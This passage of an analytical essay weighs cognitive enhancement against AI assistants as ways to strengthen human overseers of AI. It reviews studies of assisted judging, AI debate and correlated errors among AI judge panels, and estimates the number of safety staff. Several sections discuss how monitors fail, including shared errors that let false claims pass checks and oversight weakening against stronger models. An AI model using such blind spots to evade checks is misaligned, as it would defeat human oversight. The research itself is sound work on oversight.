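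Henderson explains in *How Can We Make Genomic Medicine Affordable?* that companies usually price gene therapies by value, meaning the medical costs a cure avoids and the improvement in a patient's life, rather than by production cost. Pricing them by production cost could cut prices to a tenth, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *Making Genetic Therapies Affordable and Accessible*, but a tenth of Casgevy's price is still $220,000. Montano-Campos, Adair and Basu (2026) calculated in *Cost-effectiveness of gene therapy for sickle cell disease in Uganda* that Casgevy could be cost-effective there at a reduced price, if the calculation includes benefits to society as well as to the patient. Uganda would also need hospitals able to carry out the treatment.

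### What the larger studies found

Four treatments are a small sample, and HIV drugs had an exceptional amount of political help. *Patents and the Global Diffusion of New Drugs* (Cockburn, Lanjouw and Schankerman, 2016) examined when companies launched 642 new drugs in 76 countries between 1983 and 2002. Price controls delayed launches, and longer and more extensive patent rights sped them up. Launches also came sooner in countries where demographic and economic conditions made sales more profitable.

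Patents therefore encourage a company to start selling in a country sooner, but then keep the price high for longer. In India, for example, Novo introduced Wegovy in June 2025, four years after the American launch and only nine months before the patent ended. A country that refused to protect a new enhancing drug might get cheap copies early, as Egypt did with sofosbuvir, but only if someone nearby could make them.

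Technology in general has spread much more slowly than drugs. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covered 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with newer technologies spreading faster. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, extended the work to 31 technologies and 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. After adoption, developing economies used a technology about half as intensively as advanced economies did.

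Those averages include nineteenth-century inventions, so they are too pessimistic for a new pill. The finding about intensity of use is more relevant, because a country where a few private clinics offer embryo selection counts as having adopted it, even though those clinics would add almost nothing to the number of people able to oversee AI.

### Pills that factories can copy

Factories can copy the three cheap treatments, but not Casgevy. A chemist who knows the structure of sofosbuvir can make a million courses nearly as easily as a thousand. Each dose of Casgevy must be made separately and followed by a hospital stay, so competition would remove the patent holder's profit from the price but little of the cost of making and giving the treatment.

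A drug that is easy to copy can become cheap quickly and still reach few people for decades if nobody tests patients, trains doctors or pays for it. Hydroxyurea, a pill that reduces attacks of pain in sickle cell disease and prolongs life, has had American approval since 1998. When the gene therapy Casgevy arrived, most patients in Africa and India still could not get hydroxyurea, according to AAFP's *Will the High Price of Gene Therapy for Sickle Cell Disease*, although experts thought $67 per person would pay for treatment in sub-Saharan Africa. No donor had organised a programme like the one for HIV.

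Most enhancement methods combine a part that a factory can copy with work on each individual.

| Method | What others can copy cheaply | What each person still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulant pills | The whole treatment | A prescription |
| Embryo selection | The DNA test and the genetic score | A round of IVF |
| Embryo editing | The editing molecule | IVF, then injection and checking of each embryo |
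| Brain implant | The device | Brain surgery and months of adjustment |
| Headset without surgery | The whole device | Some training |
| Gene editing in adults (untried) | Possibly the whole treatment | Possibly an infusion |

Stimulant pills are now off patent and inexpensive, but they are still not available everywhere. WHO's expert committees rejected requests to list the stimulant methylphenidate as an essential medicine in 2019 and 2021 because they were not convinced by the evidence on its benefits and harms. International drug treaties also restrict its trade.

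The tender that cut cochlear implant prices by about three quarters in China shows how much copying can lower the price of a device, but it did not increase the number of surgeons. Embryo selection has a similar limit. The genetic score it uses is a long list of numbers, which anyone could copy for free if a company published it, but IVF would still be expensive because of the labour it requires.

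Companies may also price enhancement by its value, as they do gene therapies. If each IQ point raises a $50,000 salary by 1 percent, the extra earnings from 7 more points are worth about $43,000 at birth, a little less than the top price of Herasight's test in 2025. The similarity may be a coincidence, but if the price is based on value, cheaper DNA sequencing may not lower it until a competitor offers an equally good score.

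CRISPR Therapeutics is developing a gene therapy that would edit blood stem cells inside the body, using fatty particles to carry the editor. If it works, patients could avoid having their cells processed in a laboratory, and perhaps the chemotherapy as well. Factories could then make identical doses for everyone. The proposal to raise adults' intelligence by gene editing would also depend on delivering an editor inside the body, but to the brain. It is far more speculative than embryo selection, but if it succeeded, it could spread much more like semaglutide than like IVF.

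### Cheap, but perhaps too late

Most medicines that arrive late still help whoever is alive to use them. A cheap statin works as well in 2026 as it would have in 1990. But the value of a cognitive enhancement for people overseeing AI depends on how capable AI systems are when it arrives.

Suppose that without enhancement people could judge the most advanced AI systems until year T, and that enhancement would extend this by D years. If a drug went on sale in rich countries in year t and reached poorer ones L years later, people in poorer countries would gain

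T + D − (t + L) years,

but never more than D and never less than zero. Nobody knows T or D, so any numbers are only an illustration. Take T as 2032, D as 3 years and t as 2027. If the drug followed lenacapavir's two-year path, poorer countries would get the full three years. If it took six years, about as long as hepatitis C treatment took to spread through Egypt, they would get two. At semaglutide's eight years, the copies would arrive in 2035, just as the benefit ran out.

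That example makes drugs look faster than they would be, because no powerful enhancing pill is close to sale. New drugs usually take about a decade to get from their first human trial to approval, so one that entered trials now might go on sale around 2036, the year by which Musk expects humans to have lost control of AI. On semaglutide's schedule, cheap copies would follow around 2044. The AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, only three years later. The date for embryo selection is later still, 2052, even in the richest countries.

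Governments could shorten L more easily than they could speed up the science. As a condition of funding the research, they could require licences for poorer countries, like those the Medicines Patent Pool arranged for dolutegravir after it was developed. Companies would lose few sales, because few people in those countries could pay the full price. But a state that regarded cleverer overseers as a strategic advantage would have a motive to restrict exports, which nobody had with HIV drugs.

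The delay would matter much less to a country that only wanted enhanced evaluators of its own. Buying a patented pill at $1,000 a month for 300 people would cost $3.6 million a year, which almost any government could afford. If the enhancement were a procedure at Casgevy's price, treating them would cost $660 million, more than the governments of many of the poorest countries spend on health in a year.

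## AI assistants as another way to strengthen human overseers

In AI-assisted oversight, people check an AI system's work with the help of other AI systems, which can search for evidence, point out errors or argue against an answer. This aid to judgement requires no prescription, surgery or IVF. If it worked well enough, unequal access to cognitive enhancement would matter less, because anyone with a phone could become a better overseer. Experiments show that assistants can help, but their help is least reliable when they are wrong.

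### The limits of human overseers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, treats the human overseer as a large part of the problem. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks. People make biased judgements that change with context, disagree about values, have limited attention, reason poorly about what would have happened otherwise, and can't verify work beyond their expertise.

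Enhancement would mainly address the last two. It wouldn't settle disagreements about values, and a smarter overseer would still have to read one document at a time while AI systems produced thousands. AI assistants are better suited to easing the shortage of attention, and they may also help people check work outside their field.

### Experiments with assisted judges

The most encouraging results come from a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), which asked people to rate the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time, individual people 75.1 percent, and a majority vote of several people 80.6 percent. The AI rater answered each question up to 50 times, and the researchers used the share of matching answers as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where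 confidence was 62 percent or less, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using people's ratings for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

Showing people the AI rater's search results and quotations raised the total to 91.3 percent, but only when they saw nothing else from it. Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict did better when the verdict was right and worse when it was wrong, so they gained nothing overall.

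Part of that last gain may come from practice, since people from earlier rounds could return. By a later round, individuals' accuracy without assistance had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. This kind of assistance seems to help novices more than skilled checkers, so it could narrow the gap between them.

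The benefit was smaller on harder questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani et al., 2026) tested more than 420 members of the public and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on 1,886 questions covering general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. On the questions used to compare the two, the AI was right 68.9 percent of the time and a majority vote of people 49.9 percent. The best combination of people and AI was right 69.3 percent of the time, a gain over the AI alone that was too small for the study to distinguish from zero.

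Xu and colleagues also showed people the AI's two most likely answers to the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, about the same as the AI alone. They gained 17.4 points on questions the AI got right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on questions it got wrong. Experts might have added more.

Much real oversight is closer to the work of a court clerk, who checks long files against a list of requirements. American courts often rule for a debt collector by default because the debtor never responds, and Los Angeles court staff spend about four minutes checking each such case. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) gave some of 66 law students an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passage for each recommendation. These students were 6 percent more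 accurate and 25.9 percent faster than the others. At that speed, the same staff could review about a third more cases.

Another method is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single AI adviser arguing for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which could be chance. The gain from debate is real but modest, since people ended only 7.6 percentage points above the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. Jain and colleagues found no clear difference when they showed raters two opposing AI arguments about each sentence.

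Over-reliance is not inevitable. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on court judges who receive computer-generated risk scores, found no sign that judges treated the scores as a shortcut, and one study it cites found that the scores' influence faded over time. But those judges were experienced and had their own view of each case, unlike a member of the public checking an AI's chemistry.

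These experiments also measured assistance at one moment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research by Engels and colleagues in which every oversight method they tested succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger relative to its overseer. Enhancement has the same problem, because a fixed gain in ability delays this decline only by a fixed amount. But assistants improve as AI does, so a person can gain further by switching to a newer assistant, without any new treatment.

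### How fast assistants have spread

In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, according to a Microsoft estimate reported by the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). That is about a billion people, less than four years after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Technology | People reached | Years taken | Widest gap between places |
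|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | about 1 billion users | under 4 | at least 6-fold (United Arab Emirates and the lowest-use countries) |
| IVF | about 10 million births | 47 | 350-fold (Israel and most of Africa) |
| Cochlear implants | 1 million recipients | 38 | 25-fold (Australia and South Africa) |
| Deep brain stimulation | over 160,000 patients | 22 | 18-fold (Japan and India) |

The comparison favors AI, since a person counts as a user after one use in three months. Microsoft also bases its estimates on data from its own products, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China. Even so, the difference in speed is very large.

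AI use still varies with income. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) put use in the first half of 2025 at 22.9 percent of working-age people in the Global North (mostly richer countries) and 13.1 percent in the Global South. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) put the shares at 27.5 and 15.4 percent in the first quarter of 2026. The gap grew from about 10 percentage points to 12, but the ratio, which matters more for concentration of oversight, rose only slightly, from 1.75 to 1.79.

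邱 (2026) reported in a Taiwanese newspaper article, *AI也有貧富差距？*, that Google also found a close link between AI use and GDP per person. Anthropic's *Economic Research* found that countries with 1 percent higher GDP per person used its Claude models 0.7 percent more. At that rate, a country with ten times the GDP per person would use Claude about five times as much. For IVF, the power law that Silvestri and colleagues fitted implies a 26-fold difference in use across the same income gap if patients in both countries paid the same price.

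The Claude figure is only a rough guide. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?*, Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data and found that income does not explain use well among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. It is also unclear whether poorer countries are catching up. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that the top 20 countries' share of use per person had risen from 45 to 48 percent, while differences between American states had narrowed.

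Within countries, AI use also varies with education. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, about half of American adults with a degree had used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. This nearly threefold gap is smaller than the gap in births after fertility treatment, which are around six times as common among American graduates. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reported that large firms use AI at over twice the rate of firms in general (Gibson, 2026, *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations*).

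The obstacles in the poorest countries are more basic. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing needed to use AI. It also found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* recommends cheap, specialised tools that work by text message or voice call. Such tools could help a farmer or a nurse, but they would do little to help anyone check an advanced AI system.

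Using a chatbot is also different from overseeing AI. According to Anthropic's *Economic Index January 2026 report* (2026), people use Claude most often for work, while coursework is more common in the poorest countries and personal use is more common in rich ones. The billion users could get help with checking AI if they had a reason and the authority to do it.

### Free and paid models

In the Microsoft figures, a user of a free chatbot counts the same as a subscriber to the best model available. This difference matters for oversight because an assistant's help depends heavily on how often it is right. The assistant that Xu and colleagues used was right 38 percent of the time and raised people's accuracy on their hardest questions by 10 points. If the gains they measured held for other models, an assistant that was right 80 percent of the time would raise it by about 15 points.

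A typical subscription to an AI assistant costs $20 a month, which is about a third of 1 percent of a median American household's after-tax income but 9 to 14 percent of an average Indian salary. Unlike IVF clinics, AI companies can cut prices in poorer countries because each extra user costs them little. OpenAI introduced an Indian plan at 399 rupees a month, under $5, in August 2025. Older models also get cheaper quickly, so a free assistant is often about as good as the paid one from a year or two earlier.

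That lag may be harmless to someone checking a tax return, but it is more serious for an overseer, who has to check the newest systems. Developers' staff can also use models that nobody outside the company has.

### Whether an assistant is an independent check

The strongest argument for enhancing people, even if assistants are good and cheap, is that an assistant may share the faults of the system it checks. Developers train most models on similar data by similar methods, and sometimes the checker and the system are the same model. An enhanced person would have learned to think without that training. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, warns that AI-produced safety research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects. A comment in *Scalable oversight at Resolution* similarly argues that models which make the same errors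 cannot check one another independently.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers both accept a false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then:

both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A correlation of 0 means that knowing one checker's errors doesn't help predict the other's, and 1 means that the two always err together. Suppose each checker accepts 20 percent of false claims. Then 4 percent of false claims would get past both checkers if their errors were independent, and 9.8 percent would if the correlation were 0.36.

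One reply to the objection is to use assistants from different developers. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 models by training simple classifiers to read each model's internal activity. Pairing different model families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. According to the formula, improving accuracy would help more than adding variety. Halving both checkers' error rates to 10 percent while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would cut shared errors to 4.2 percent.

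Larger panels of AI judges don't solve the problem either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related. A panel of k judges is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)φ) independent judges, where φ is the average correlation between their errors. With φ at 0.39, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent if they had been independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a different panel of ten models was equivalent to 3.5 independent judges.

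Better models may make this worse. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) both found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

The other reply is that ordinary people can provide the independence through spot checks. Kohli estimated that ten people were equivalent to 4 to 6 independent votes, about twice the figure for the AI panel. This probably overstates the difference, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so any mistake that most people make would count as correct.

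The results from Xu and colleagues suggest that people's errors are less independent of AI errors than the objection assumes. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9 percent of questions. Given how often each was wrong, that implies a correlation of about 0.29 between their errors, close to what Gorbett and colleagues found between model families. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks, and much of the correlation must come from some questions being hard for everyone. The exceptions were two of the three deception-detection tests, where human and AI errors overlapped less. People noticed manipulation and signs of everyday fraud, while the AI was better at technical threats.

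Even imperfect spot checks can catch an error that occurs often. In the same data, people were right on about 29 percent of the questions the AI got wrong. Suppose people check a random 1 percent of an assistant's verdicts and catch errors at that rate. If the assistant makes the same mistake 1,000 times, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.29)^1000, or about 95 percent. If it makes the mistake ten times, the chance is 3 percent. The checkers should reach their own view before they see the assistant's verdict, because the verdicts misled raters in the DeepMind study.

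For common errors, then, hiring twice as many ordinary checkers would do as much as making each one twice as good at catching mistakes. The case for enhancement is stronger where a single error would be disastrous, the situation Yudkowsky and Soares fear. Checking everything would still leave a 71 percent chance of missing such an error, and each extra checker would help less than the last because people make some of the same mistakes. No one knows whether enhanced people would catch more. Researchers could begin to find out by giving stimulants to people checking AI answers, which none of the drug trials described earlier did.

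## Would enhancement concentrate oversight in few hands?

Few people oversee the most advanced AI today, so oversight is already concentrated without enhancement. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full time on technical AI safety and another 500 on policy, advocacy and related research, together about one person in 7.5 million. The estimate is rough because its author guessed the size of each organisation from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years, and suggested that the technical count might still be 50 to 100 percent too low. Even with that correction, the total would be a few thousand at most.

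Counts of safety staff inside AI companies depend heavily on how safety work is defined. The same analysis put 40 technical safety researchers at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, suggested that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at those three companies and xAI, including roughly 200 at OpenAI. That is about 13 times the 15 researchers in the other count. By either count, a large share of the people who can see the newest systems work for the companies that build them.

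Governments employ fewer. Britain's AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models, according to DSIT, the ministry that runs it. The European Commission's AI Office has more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 work in its safety unit, as reported by Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

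Most of the leading developers are in the United States, but the British institute has almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The think tank IFP estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do the work the government has assigned it, and has about $15 million. NIST (2026), which houses CAISI, said at the end of September that the team assessing frontier models was not hiring.

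Chinese organisations account for about 45 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 analysis, and its lists seem to include no organisation based in Africa, India or Latin America. Because the lists are in English, they probably miss many Chinese researchers, but they are very unlikely to miss hundreds of overseers in Lagos or Dhaka.

For most oversight work, the shortage today is of jobs, training and access to the systems, not of clever people. If the normal curve holds worldwide, about 11 million people have IQs above 145, including around 360,000 American adults. Even if all of today's 1,100 safety workers scored that high, they would make up only one in 10,000 of that group. Most of the rest have no relevant training, but governments and companies could train some of them far sooner than anyone could raise a generation of selected children.

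### The best, the sum and the weakest

Whether it matters that only a few people are enhanced depends on how individual efforts combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that they don't always add up. If several batteries fire at one incoming missile, it is enough for the best shot to hit. If each family on a low-lying island builds its own stretch of sea wall, the lowest stretch determines whether everyone floods. Oversight includes both kinds of work, as well as work in which contributions add up.

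Solving alignment depends mostly on the best contributor. One team that found a correct solution could publish it, and a thousand weaker teams would add little. Unequal access is therefore no obstacle if the right people get the enhancement. If six researchers were chosen at random from 600 whose ability follows a normal curve, and each gained 15 IQ points, one of the six would become the best researcher only about one time in eight. If a director instead enhanced the best six, the top score would rise by 15 points.

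Finding a solution would not be enough to make the world safe, though. Other people would also have to recognise that it is correct, and every developer able to build a dangerous system would have to use it. Yudkowsky and Soares would require a halt to AI development first, to address the risk that one reckless company ignores the solution.

When people check many deployments, their combined output is closer to the sum of what each person does. Suppose 1,000 people each check 40 cases a day, and ten of them become 25 percent faster. The daily total rises from 40,000 to 40,100. Hiring ten more people instead would add 400, so enhancing a few checkers is a poor way to raise the total. An AI assistant that made all 1,000 people 25 percent faster, as one did for law students checking court files, would add 10,000.

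When each country polices its own AI developers, the outcome depends largely on the weakest regulator. A company that dislikes strict regulators can move its work to a country with lax ones, and a dangerous system built there can do harm everywhere. Enhancing regulators in countries that already have good ones wouldn't prevent this. The European Union has reduced the problem for general-purpose models, because the AI Office has enforced the rules for them across the whole Union since 2 August 2026. For most other AI systems, national authorities enforce the bans and transparency rules, and this depends on each member state giving its authority enough resources, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

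For now, though, the weakest link is unlikely to be a poor country. Very few countries have companies that can train the most advanced models, and most of those companies are American or Chinese. A shortage of enhanced regulators in Malawi does little harm as long as nobody trains such models there. The shortage would matter more if training became cheap.

Real cases usually fall between these types. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (Cornes 2007) describes "weaker link" goods, for which low contributions matter most but high ones still help. Testing AI models seems to be like this, since British testers partly made up for a weak American agency. According to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their mid-2026 models listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found and none from CAISI.

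Hirshleifer's distinction also helps predict how much each country would contribute. Countries should be most tempted to leave the work to others when only the best contribution counts, and least tempted when the weakest contribution decides the result. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in laboratory games. If governments behave like the players, most will leave alignment to whichever country has the strongest team. The other countries' experts would then fall further behind, even though nobody had denied them an enhancement.

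### Enhanced people's share of the top

A simple formula estimates how much of the ablest group a minority of enhanced people would make up. Let p be the share of the population who get an enhancement and d their gain, in standard deviations. Let t be the threshold for doing some difficult work, in standard deviations above the average, and let Q(t) be the share of unenhanced people above it. Then the enhanced people's share of everyone above the threshold is:

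pQ(t − d) / [pQ(t − d) + (1 − p)Q(t)]

If 1 percent of people gain 15 IQ points and the threshold is an IQ of 145, d is 1 and t is 3. An enhanced person then has a Q(2), or 2.3 percent, chance of being above the threshold, compared with Q(3), or 0.135 percent, for everyone else. Enhanced people therefore make up about 15 percent of those above the threshold.

| Gain for 1 percent of people | Their share above 130 | Their share above 145 | Their share above 160 |
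|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1.6% | 2% | 2.3% |
| 7 points | 2.7% | 4% | 6% |
| 15 points | 7% | 15% | 30% |
| 30 points | 18% | 54% | 88% |

The top two rows show roughly the most that today's pills and embryo tests might add. If a random 1 percent of people were enhanced, a 3-point gain would barely raise their share of high scorers above 1 percent. A 7-point gain would quadruple their share, but 96 percent of high scorers would still be unenhanced, and the first children born from embryo selection could not work as overseers until the 2050s. Nobody has the enhancements in the lower rows.

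The formula also gives the share of the population that would have to be enhanced for enhanced people to make up half of those above 145. That share is 19 percent for a gain of 7 points, about 6 percent for 15 points, and less than 1 percent for 30 points. Whether oversight ends up in few hands depends at least as much on how strong the enhancement is as on how few people get it.

The largest assumption is that IQ stands in for skill at oversight, which it does only partly. Estimates of the correlation between mental test scores and job performance run from about 0.3 to 0.5. If the correlation for oversight were 0.5, and IQ gained through enhancement improved skill at the same rate, a 15-point gain would raise skill by only half a standard deviation. The enhanced 1 percent would then make up about 4 percent of those above the threshold, down from 15 percent. For a 30-point gain, their share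 would fall from 54 to 15 percent.

The table also assumes that everyone gains the same amount, that the normal curve holds far into the tail, and that the people who get the enhancement are a random sample. Errors in the first two assumptions could push the results either way. The third is almost certainly false, and how the recipients would differ from a random sample depends on who chooses them.

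### Buyers, employers and public programmes

If families buy enhancement privately, the buyers will mostly be well off and well educated, as IVF patients are. Suppose 1 percent of families buy embryo selection, and their children would have had an average IQ of 107.5 without it. With no enhancement, those children would make up 4.4 percent of people with IQs above 145. Selection that added 7 points would raise their share to about 14 percent, partly because the group was already ahead.

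These people would, however, grow up in thousands of families with no shared purpose, and most would become lawyers, doctors or software engineers. Private purchase would concentrate the ability to oversee AI in a social class without giving anyone in particular control of it. Benson-Tilsen's *The principle of genomic liberty* defends something close to this route, since it would make parents' right to choose their children's genomes a guiding principle for legislation. The principle mainly limits what the state may forbid, and it doesn't oblige anyone to pay for families who can't afford enhancement.

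An AI company could afford to enhance its whole safety staff, and would have good reason to start with its best people. The people best able to judge its systems would then depend on a company that profits from them. Employees might also find it hard to refuse enhancement. For decades, the US Air Force has allowed pilots to take stimulants on long missions. This is officially a choice, but a pilot who declines may worry about losing the mission. Safety researchers whose colleagues had all accepted an implant would face similar pressure.

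A state could go further, because it could search its whole population for candidates. On the normal curve, about 2,400 people in the world have IQs above 175 and about eight are above 190. If a state recruited 300 of the 2,400 and raised each of them by 15 points, it would employ 300 of the roughly 308 people above 190. No test can measure ability that high, and the curve may well be wrong there. But the example shows why a tiny programme could matter more than a large market, even though 300 people are a negligible share of the 11 million with IQs above 145.

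Public provision would do the most for tasks that depend on the sum of people's contributions. If 60 percent of a population gained 7 IQ points, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would almost triple. If only 1 percent did, it would rise by 3 percent. Nobody could provide embryo selection on that scale, because even in Taiwan only 12 percent of babies are conceived by IVF. If somebody invented a safe pill that improved reasoning, it could reach 60 percent of people. Free provision would still favour the better off to some degree, as free IVF does in Denmark, but it would make the enhanced group so large that no employer could employ most of it.

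The three routes concentrate oversight in different ways. Selection by a state or company is the one that suits a small expert team, but it also gives a single organisation the most control.

### Choosing altruists

Yudkowsky and Soares expect the risk of a power grab by an enhanced group to be manageable if its members are altruistic, enhancement is slow and incentives are good. On If Anyone Builds It, they accept that the ordinary problem of self-serving members matters much more when the group's task is to create superintelligence.

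Even careful selection could admit some people who would abuse power. Suppose one candidate in twenty would abuse great power, and selectors reject 80 percent of those people and 20 percent of the rest. About 1.3 percent of those accepted would still be potential abusers. A team of 30 would have a one-in-three chance of including at least one, and a team of 300 would include about four. These figures are invented, and real screening might be better or worse. People who want power may also be more likely to apply, and they have good reason to seem altruistic.

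A single abuser in an enhanced team would not amount to a power grab, because the other members would be just as able and could watch their colleague. American nuclear crews follow a similar rule that no one may be alone with a weapon, which works because each crew member understands what the other is doing. An enhanced team could apply such a rule internally, so the main danger is several members acting together, or an employer directing all of them. Selecting altruists helps little against a malicious employer, because the employer does the selecting.

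Choosing altruists is also harder with genetic methods, because nobody can tell whether an embryo will grow up altruistic. Selectors could choose kind and honest adults before giving them an implant or a drug, but with embryo selection or editing they would have to enhance first and look for the altruists 25 years later. Even a small team chosen this way would therefore require a large enhanced population.

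Slow enhancement is the most useful of the conditions. If a team's ability rose by a few points a year, ordinary experts could follow its work for a time and see how its members behaved as their influence grew. But people often behave well until they have enough power not to need anyone's approval, so a good early record would be limited evidence of later behavior.

Any such plan should also be compared with how oversight works now. In mid-2026 the American government blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer describes that decision as the result of a struggle for influence among a few presidential advisers, business leaders and cabinet members, and says CAISI's testing had little effect on the outcome. A publicly appointed team of altruists might well be more trustworthy than that process, even if it concentrated expertise further.

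### How widely is widely available?

Benson-Tilsen takes the risk that a few people will capture the technology more seriously than many supporters of enhancement do. In an essay on amplification and AI risk, Benson-Tilsen describes two ways in which a technology that empowers only a few people can stop the majority from restraining them. A minority who already want to do something dangerous may get hold of it and evade regulation, or the people who have access may start to behave worse because they have it. Benson-Tilsen therefore sets the condition that amplification be widely available, but doesn't say how widely.

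The tail calculation gives one possible answer. The unenhanced would remain the majority of people above 145 as long as fewer than about a fifth of the population had a 7-point gain. With a 30-point gain, they would lose their majority once 1 percent had it. Weak enhancement could therefore easily avoid a period in which a small group held most of the highest ability, but strong enhancement, which Benson-Tilsen wants, would have to reach most people fairly quickly to do so. No treatment that needs IVF or surgery has spread to most people that quickly.

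A majority doesn't need to be cleverer than a minority to restrain it. Voters regulate banks, drug companies and nuclear power stations whose staff know far more than they do. They rely on laws, inspectors and the power to withdraw a licence. Benson-Tilsen's condition seems too strict if it requires the majority to match the minority's ability, but reasonable if it requires only that enough people outside the minority, including inspectors and judges, can follow what the minority is doing.

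### Rich countries and poor ones

A commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post on genomic liberty feared that people would use the principle to justify a world in which rich countries' citizens had children whom everyone, in rich and poor countries alike, saw as superior. Rich states could afford to subsidise enhancement for their own people, the commenter argued, so the gap within them might stay small while the gap between countries grew. The commenter thought the resulting resentment would push countries towards nationalism just when they needed to cooperate on AI.

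Another reader replied that rich countries already spend far more on education, and that this has been good for everyone. That is a strong reply for medicine and science, since a vaccine discovered in Boston also protects people in Bamako, but it is weaker for oversight. When an American laboratory and an American agency both declare a model safe, a country without skilled evaluators of its own has to take their word for it, even if it is better off in absolute terms.

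Benson-Tilsen admitted to having thought mainly about inequality within countries, and then gave several reasons for optimism:

- Most research on reproductive genetics is academic and public, so a government would find it harder to withhold than advanced computer chips.
- Gains probably have a ceiling, which would let countries that started late catch up.
- Uptake will begin slowly and accelerate once people see the results, and people everywhere will see them at about the same time.

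The last argument doesn't account for the fact that nobody can receive embryo selection later in life. Suppose one country began selecting embryos on a large scale in 2027, and others waited until the first children were ten years old and clearly doing well. The others would start about 11 birth years behind, and 11 birth years make up more than a quarter of a workforce aged 25 to 65.

But the gap might not be very large. If the first country selected embryos in 12 percent of births, the share that now come from IVF in Taiwan, and each selected child gained 7 IQ points, the average for those birth years would rise by less than one point. The number of people above 145 would rise by about 38 percent. That increase might usefully enlarge the country's pool of researchers, but would hardly let the country dominate the world. The two countries' schools and universities would probably matter more.

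Benson-Tilsen also asked for examples of technologies that should have reached everyone but stalled, and a reader offered nuclear energy. IVF is a better example, because it is still scarce in most of Africa, where infertility is common. Embryo selection requires IVF, which depends on skilled staff, so public research and cheap DNA tests would not be enough to spread it.

Another participant in the discussion argued that laws protecting individual choice count for less in a cold war, when a technology threatens to change the balance of power. Fear that a rival believes in enhancement is enough to make governments compete over it, even without good evidence that it works. Such a contest would be especially harmful to Yudkowsky and Soares's plan, which depends on countries trusting each other to keep to a halt for decades. A country that ran a secret programme to create supergeniuses would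 seem to be preparing to break the halt.

Opening the programme to several countries would reduce this danger. Inspectors from rival states could work in the same team, and each government would have its own experts who understood the results. This would sacrifice some secrecy and speed, but speed matters less in a plan that already assumes a long halt than it does in a race. A solution to alignment would also be more useful if people in Beijing, Brussels and Washington could all vouch for it.

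### An institution for spreading innovations

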